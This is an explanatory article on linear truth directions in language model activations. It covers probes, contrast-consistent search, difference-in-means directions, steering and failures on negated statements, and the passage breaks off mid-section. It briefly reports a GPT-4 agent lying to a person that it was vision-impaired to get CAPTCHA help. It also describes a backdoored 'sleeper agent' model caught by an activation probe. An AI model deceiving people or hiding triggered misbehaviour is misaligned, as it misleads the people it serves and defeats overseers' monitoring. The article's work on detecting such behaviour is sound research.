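# Linear representations of truth in language model activations and the geometry of belief updating

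## What does it mean for a model to represent truth along a direction?

A large language model, a program that predicts text, computes long lists of internal numbers as it processes a sentence. Since about 2022, researchers have found that they can often tell whether the sentence is true from a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible lists, and researchers call it a *truth direction*.

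Truth directions are of interest partly for practical reasons. Models output falsehoods, sometimes when other evidence suggests that they had the right answer available. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that told a person it was vision-impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA, after writing in its private notes that it should make up an excuse. A readout of the model's activations might expose a case like this even when the model writes no such notes. Researchers also study whether and how the readout changes when new evidence, a long conversation or the model's own reasoning changes its answer.

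### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The vector for "in" takes up information from "New" and "Orleans". After the last layer, the model uses that one vector to predict the next word, ideally "Louisiana".

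Layers do not replace the vector they receive. Each one adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. For a given token, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers have added so far, and information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the results into next-token probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Each row yields a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, which is the same kind of calculation that researchers use to look for representations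 of truth.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If the words and the full stop count as one token each, "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens and gives 256 activations to choose from. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow common practice and use the final token. Attention only carries information forward through the text, so only the final position can draw on the whole sentence.

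### Features as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect any one of those numbers to stand for truth or for the subject of the sentence. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Because no single coordinate is special, researchers look for meaning in directions, which combine many coordinates.

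The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that directions carry meaning. An early hint came from word vectors in the 2010s, where the step from "woman" to "man" was roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the modern version two parts. How far an activation lies along a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

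Researchers dispute how much of a model works this way. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, looks false because some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version is that at least some features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. The choice of feature matters in one of their examples, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A weighted sum could tell white pieces from black ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. The same method reached 99% when researchers used it to tell "my piece" from "your piece",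 so the board information was linearly available under a description they had not tried first.

"Model M represents truth linearly" is shorthand for a claim about certain statements at a certain layer, and the claim may fail for other statements or at another layer. Many researchers also suspect that models represent more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. If so, feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a direction that tracks truth will also pick up a little of other features.

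### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. The weights form a vector w with as many entries as the activation. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation μ of the training data, so that zero falls in the middle, and then compute

score = w · (h − μ),

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". A standard S-shaped function can turn the score into a probability.

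Suppose that a two-dimensional probe has the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) and that the activations are already centred. The activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the probe labels the statement true, with a probability of about 0.88. The activation (−1, −0.5) scores −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, so the probe labels that statement false, with a probability of truth of about 0.27. Because (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, the score is also the signed length of the activation's projection onto that direction.

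Moving an activation at right angles to the direction does not change its score. The activation (−2, 4) is far from (2, 1), but it also scores 2.0. In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, the probe discards 4,095 of them in this way, so two sentences can get the same truth score while differing in everything else the model represents about them.

A more elaborate classifier would usually score better than a weighted sum, but Barez and colleagues explain that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from unrelated clues in the activation. A weighted sum can do much less of this, so its success is better evidence of how the model has arranged the information.

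### Training, testing and transfer

To find w, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, record the activations, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels. A good fit proves very little, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Poulis and colleagues, for example, train one of their probes on 1,116 statements about cities, with 4,096 weights to adjust. They therefore judge the probe only by its performance on a test set of another 478 statements. As a control, some researchers also train a probe on random labels and check how much better a probe trained on the real labels does.

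A test set drawn from the same template as the training data is still an easy test, because a probe trained on sentences about cities might have learned something about cities and countries that happens to correlate with truth. A harder test is *transfer*, in which researchers train the probe on one kind of statement, such as city locations, and apply it unchanged to another, such as Spanish vocabulary.

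Probes are usually evaluated by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5, and two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on how the statements are ranked, adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it, even though a probe with a threshold of 0 would then label all four statements true. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC on new data but still need a new threshold to classify the statements accurately.

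An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to statements containing "not". At layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly but ranked the false statement higher in nearly every pair. An AUROC of 0.5 would have suggested that the direction was unrelated to truth in the negated statements. A value near 0 suggests that the direction tracks some other property, which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

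### Steering

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output, whereas a probe only reads the activations. In the two-dimensional example, adding three times the direction, (1.8, 2.4), to the "false" activation (−1, −0.5) gives (0.8, 1.9). The new point scores 2.0, the same as the "true" activation, and its component at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

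Adding a vector along the truth direction to a false statement's activation changes its score by simple arithmetic, so the experiment tests how the model then behaves. If the later layers use this direction, the model should now treat the false statement as true, and Marks and Tegmark report such an effect in their early experiments on truth directions. Steering has its own weaknesses as evidence. Barez and colleagues note that an added vector may disturb several features at once, or may produce the expected output by a route that the model does not normally take. A direction that works on one set of inputs may also fail on others.

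### Decodable, used, believed

If a probe classifies new statements accurately, we can conclude that their truth is *decodable* from the activations, at least as far as the test statements separate truth from properties that correlate with it. This does not yet show that the model *uses* the information, still less that it *believes* anything. Much of the argument over truth directions comes from confusing these three claims.

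The residual stream can contain information that doesn't affect the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had picked a wrong one from roughly fifty candidates. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. This isn't enough to conclude that the model "knew" the right answer, because the probe was trained on the correct answers.

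For some purposes, it is enough that a property can be decoded from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its input. A simple direction, built from prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. An alarm like this only has to go off at the right time, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself relies on that direction.

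Showing that a model uses the information along a direction requires an intervention, such as steering. Another intervention is to remove the activation's component along the direction and test whether the model gets worse at the task. This would turn the example activation (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. If the model gets worse, that is evidence that it used the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If performance does not change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

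The standard for calling a representation a belief is higher still. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan used to infer whether a person accepts a claim. They propose philosophical criteria that an internal representation should meet, to some degree, before anyone calls it belief-like, and the model's use of the representation is only one of them. Many experimenters use "belief" more loosely, for whatever a readout or the model's behaviour indicates, and most of the experimental results make sense in this looser sense.

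### Statements read and answers given

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the truth or falsehood of declarative statements. They take statements written by a researcher, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and ask whether a model's activations reflect that the statement is false. They exclude question answering because, by their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude obedience, since a model told to answer incorrectly can follow its instructions by writing the false sentence that Paris is in Egypt.

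Other researchers train probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues treat this as a separate line of work, with good reason. Such a probe could do well by detecting that a question is hard, before the model has written any answer. That would be useful for predicting errors, but it would not be evidence about whether the model distinguishes true statements from false ones.

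Some experiments fall in between. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model a yes-or-no question, fill in "Yes" or "No" as though the model had replied, and record the activation at that word. The reply looks like the model's output, but the researchers choose it, so they can compare the true answer with the false one for every question.

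### Change across layers and across tokens

Each activation has a layer and a position in the text, so a truth score can change from layer to layer or from token to token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, picture the residual stream as running vertically, through the layers at one token, and attention as running horizontally, from one token to another.

Vertical change occurs across layers while the text stays the same, and later layers can draw on more computation. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple city statements were nearly perfect from about layer 8 of 32, whereas probes for arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers. The direction of the probes for city statements also changed across layers, and it varied more among early layers than among late ones. Researchers therefore usually fit a separate probe at each layer.

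Horizontal change happens as text accumulates, and it is the kind that matters for belief updating. The activations for a token do not change once the model has computed them, because later tokens cannot affect them. If a document makes a claim in its first paragraph and retracts it in its tenth, the activations over the first paragraph stay the same, and any revision can show up only at later positions. Researchers therefore compare readings from successively later positions, often by asking the model the same question at different points in the text.

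Researchers in this area tend to use a *frozen probe*, which they fit once and then apply unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues fitted one on questions with no preceding text, then ran it on similar questions after a short exchange declaring that it was "opposite day". Within a few turns, false answers scored higher than true ones. The scores alone fit two explanations. The model may have changed its assessment of the facts, or the probe's direction may have been tracking which answer the model would treat as the correct reply, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely.

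## How is a truth direction found, and what did the first experiments show?

Researchers usually fit a linear probe using statements already labelled true or false. The labels record what people believe, and people may be wrong or unable to judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a truth direction without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A year later, Marks and Tegmark returned to labels but chose statements so simple that the labels were beyond dispute. They then tested whether the direction they found affected the model's output.

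### Contrast-consistent search

The label-free method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues turn each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but the method uses no labels showing which.

The two texts also end in different words, and this leaves a strong mark on the activations. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts each adjusted activation into a probability that the text is true: p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

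loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part of the loss is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The second part, the confidence term, penalises this because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the first probe.

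The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards can also reach a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation, although they also describe a way to choose without labels.

The first CCS experiments covered six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Compared with direct questions, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. Probes trained only on Amazon product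 reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that the direction was not specific to one task.

In the experiment that attracted the most interest, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that CCS read out knowledge the model had stopped expressing, but a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about models that output falsehoods despite having better information.

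### Other features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. This refutes Burns and colleagues' argument that few features other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions.

The proof uses an arbitrary property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any trained probe can be turned into another that has the same loss but sorts the questions by an arbitrary property. The theorems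 only prove that such probes exist. Most of them may be impossible to express as linear probes, so it takes experiments to find out which feature CCS finds in practice.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. The training runs differed only in their random starting weights, and in a substantial number of them CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

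A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". CCS then tended to recover Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

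These results do not by themselves show that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, when the prompt states her opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all their experiments, so the correct answer was still decodable, but CCS had found a more prominent feature instead.

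Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency conditions would fix this. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be consistent too. A stricter logical test would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but it would not distinguish the model's own assessment from its representation of someone else's.

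### Why the method often works anyway

If the consistency conditions don't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS often finds it. One clue is in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues also tested a much simpler method with no consistency term. This method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS.

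In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn. On statements about cities, the full method was 99% accurate in Llama-2-7B, compared with 98% for the confidence term alone and 70% for the consistency term alone. A linear probe can produce probabilities near 0 and 1 only if the activations spread widely along its direction. The confidence term therefore favours high-variance directions, which often include truth when the contrast pairs are well made.

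Consistency alone is not enough to identify a truth direction. Along any direction with almost no variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose a relative measure. Truth should push the two activations in a pair in opposite directions, so its contribution cancels when they are added, whereas a feature that both texts share, such as their subject, does not cancel. The best candidate is a direction along which the sums vary little compared with the activations themselves.

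A standard matrix calculation finds this direction exactly, without random starting weights, along with a ranked list of alternatives. Its accuracy is about the same as that of CCS on datasets where CCS works reliably. The list helps on datasets where CCS is unreliable, such as COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. CCS probes averaged 59% accuracy on COPA, and the best one reached 68%. The top direction on Schouten and Bloem's list tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

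*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to remove other prominent features before searching for a direction. Both approaches make CCS more reliable, but neither guarantees that the direction it finds represents truth. Schouten and Bloem recognised the sentiment direction in COPA by reading the examples that scored highest on it.

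### Simple statements with known labels

Marks and Tegmark built datasets in which almost nothing varies except truth. One contains 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". Another has 354 statements about what Spanish words mean, and two more each have 1,980 statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They also tested on messier collections from earlier research, including one of 31,960 factual claims on many topics.

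The statements have to be constructed carefully because a probe can learn any pattern that predicts their labels, even one unrelated to truth. If the false statements had used countries chosen at random, a sentence ending in "China" would nearly always have been true, since China has so many large cities. Marks and Tegmark instead drew the country for each false statement in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements. In the "and" statements, they made each half true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both halves are true half of the time.

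The most obvious rival explanation is that the probe detects *probable* text. Models are trained to predict text, and true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. For the affirmative statements, truth correlates with the log-probability that Meta's Llama-2-70B assigns to the sentence, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. Negation reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations, so a probe that tracked only probability would misclassify most of these.

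As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely". It has 10,000 passages that state no particular fact, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained on it learns to detect probable text without any truth labels.

### Locating the relevant activations

Most of a model's activations are probably unrelated to whether the input sentence is true. To find the relevant ones, Marks and Tegmark used *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes.

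They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model should complete with FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the model's activations. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run. If the model's answer shifted towards TRUE, that activation carried information that affected the answer.

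In Llama-2-13B, the replacements had a large effect in three places. The first was at the name of the city in the early layers, where the model presumably represents Chicago or Toronto. The second was at the very end of the prompt in the late layers, where the model already has its answer. The third was in between, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so its activations must contain information from the preceding sentence. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model represents the truth of the statement at this third place, and they used the layer 15 activation at the full stop for most of their later work on this model. In Llama-2-70B, the full stop played this role for city statements but not for translations.

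Patching can show where the relevant information is, but it copies a whole activation, including everything represented there about Toronto and Canada, so it can't show that the information concerns truth. Showing that requires a different method.

### Plots and transfer

Marks and Tegmark first applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to the activations. Without using labels, PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. When they plotted each of the simple datasets along its top two components and coloured the points by truth, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in Llama-2-13B and 70B.

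The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. The main axis for city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But at layer 12 of Llama-2-13B, it was roughly perpendicular to the axis for the negations of those statements. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the same model and along a shared direction in Llama-2-70B. In the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, the number statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

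In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for narrower features that sometimes correlate with truth. It might represent truth separately for each kind of statement. Or it might have one truth direction and other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others.

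They illustrate the last explanation with the directions (1, 1) for truth and (−1, 1) for a feature such as the close association between a city and its country. Among affirmative statements, the true ones score high on both features, so true and false statements separate along (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). Among negated statements, the true ones score high on truth and low on association, so true and false statements separate along (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). These two axes are at right angles even though the model has a single truth direction. Training a probe on both datasets cancels the association feature and leaves (1, 1).

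This predicts that training on statements together with their opposites should improve transfer, and it did. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since probes that had trained on sentences with "not" did better on other sentences with "not". The number statements are a harder test. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in Llama-2-13B and 70B, though the two subjects have almost nothing in common. Wording cannot explain this, as a classifier that saw only the text scored 49% on the same transfer in a test by Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*

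The probes trained on "likely" text did well on the affirmative translations, as the correlation of 0.95 would suggest. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those in which true statements tend to be improbable. The larger models must therefore linearly represent some property that tracks truth better than probability does. Because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, that property could still be something related to truth, such as being commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark list this as a limitation.

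### Difference in means and logistic regression

So far it hasn't mattered how a probe chooses its weights. The standard way to fit them to the labels is logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark proposed something simpler. They take the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the *difference-in-means direction*. They call it the mass-mean direction, after a steering method by Kenneth Li and colleagues. To use it as a probe, they centre the activation x and compute

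p(x) = σ(θ · x),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, they add a correction:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each group, true and false. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which statements vary for reasons unrelated to truth. The corrected probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a classification method from 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, it has the same direction as logistic regression if both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with equal covariance.

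A two-dimensional example shows why the correction matters. Suppose that every activation has the form

t(1, 0) + f(1, 1),

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The number f measures an unrelated feature, perhaps how formal the sentence is, and averages zero in both groups. The average true activation is then (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), so the difference in means recovers the direction (1, 0), along which the model represents truth.

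This direction is a poor classifier, because formality also affects the score. A true statement with f = −2 has the activation (1, 0) + (−2, −2) = (−1, −2). Its score along (1, 0) is −1, so the probe labels it false. The direction (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly, because the score of any activation along it is (t + f) − f = t, which does not depend on formality. The covariance correction gives nearly the same direction. If f has a variance of 1 and the data contain noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction, the corrected weights are proportional to (1, −0.99).

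For steering, however, the truth direction (2, 0) works better than the separator (1, −1). A false statement with f = 0.5 has the activation (−0.5, 0.5). Adding (2, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5), the activation of a true statement with the same f. Adding (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), the activation of a true but less formal statement, with f = −0.5. The separator is tilted away from the truth direction to cancel an unrelated feature, so adding it to an activation also changes that feature.

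This distinction comes from neuroimaging, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses its vocabulary. A *filter* is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a *pattern* is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) made the same point about linear models in general, whose weights mainly cancel distracting variation. One can also convert a filter back into a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that multiplying the corrected probe's weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations recovers the difference in means. In the example, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0).

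*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions found by logistic regression and the difference in means. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The two directions were closer when the two groups of activations separated more cleanly. For compassionate versus uncompassionate text, the similarities were 0.98 and 0.99 in two models. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model whose honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

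The uncorrected difference in means usually classifies less accurately than logistic regression when the training and test data are alike. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs for factual correctness in Google's small Gemma-2-2b of 0.66 for the difference in means, 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference in means with the covariance correction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that logistic regression was among the most accurate methods and that the difference in means gave reasonable results.

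When Marks and Tegmark tested transfer to other datasets, however, the uncorrected version did about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models. The example suggests why the uncorrected version's disadvantage could shrink on new data. The direction (1, −1) cancels formality, which varied in the training data. If a new dataset varies along (0, 1) instead, that variation doesn't affect scores along (1, 0) but adds noise to scores along (1, −1).

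### Interventions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark steered it. Each prompt gave two labelled examples of Spanish translations, then a new translation, then "This statement is:". If the new statement was false, they added the truth direction to the activations that patching had identified at the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted it. Most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so an effect on Spanish vocabulary would show that the model uses them for other subjects too.

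They measure the effect as follows. For each statement, they take the probability that the model outputs TRUE minus the probability that it outputs FALSE. Let D⁺ be the average of this difference over true statements, D⁻ the average over false statements, and D* the average over false statements after the intervention. The *normalised indirect effect* is

NIE = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻).

If D⁻ is −0.6, D⁺ is 0.4 and the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.25, the NIE is 0.85/1.0 = 0.85. A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect. At 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, and above 1 it does so more confidently. For true statements, the formula swaps the roles of the two groups.

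| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
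| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
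| "Likely" text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

When trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-in-means probe gave a direction that almost completely reversed Llama-2-13B's labels, with effects of 0.85 and 0.97, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression. The probes had similar accuracy on these translations, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used a direction. In the larger model, the methods' effects were much closer, and logistic regression had slightly larger effects in two of the comparisons.

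Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They made each one just long enough to move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe, so the further a direction tilts from the difference in means, the shorter its vector. In the two-dimensional example, (1, −1) has a length of 1.41 and (2, 0) a length of 2. If later layers use (1, 0) as the truth direction, the first vector moves activations only half as far along it as the second. Logistic regression may have done badly in part because it pushed the activations less.

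Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects. They adjust the strength of each intervention until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences by the same amount. They also vary the covariance correction gradually, which gives a series of directions between the corrected probe and the plain difference in means. In three recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the best probe for truthful answers steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. The difference in means was worse at classification, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes. This supports Marks and Tegmark's choice of direction for steering truth, but for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

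Some results in the table remain unexplained. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in Llama-2-13B it reduced the effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising. They also ask why cities and their negations worked poorly in the 70B model. That question is puzzling because the effects in their table are 0.81 and 0.95, among the stronger results for that model.

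The most awkward result is that the control direction also worked. This direction, the difference in means for "likely" text, contains no information about which statements are true, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in Llama-2-13B, more than some of the truth directions achieved. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true translations are nearly always the probable ones, so pushing activations towards "probable" also pushes them towards "true". Among negated translations, true statements tend to be improbable, so the two directions should have different effects there. The interventions covered only affirmative translations, so they don't show how much of the steering effect comes from truth and how much from probability.

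## Why do truth probes fail on negated and multi-step statements?

Negation is a basic test for a truth probe. A probe that tracks truth should score "The earth orbits the sun" high and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" low. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that early probes failed this test.

### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose probes were small neural networks rather than weighted sums. The probes read activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. After training on affirmative statements about other topics, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions of such statements.

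About half of the negated statements were true, so accuracy this far below 50% means that the probes tended to get truth backwards.

Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth only in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". That particular property cannot explain the result, because a probe that had learned it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. When they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

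They also tried CCS, the label-free method, on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Probes on the last layer gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation is supposed to prevent this. The subtraction may have failed because these probes had a hidden layer, which can detect differences other than a shift in the average.

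### A second truth direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with a second direction. They collected statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and wrote a negated version of each. They then recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They approximate each activation as

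a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation of the dataset, and the affirmative and negated statements on a topic count as separate datasets. The truth label τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The polarity p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues fit both vectors to the recorded activations by least squares.

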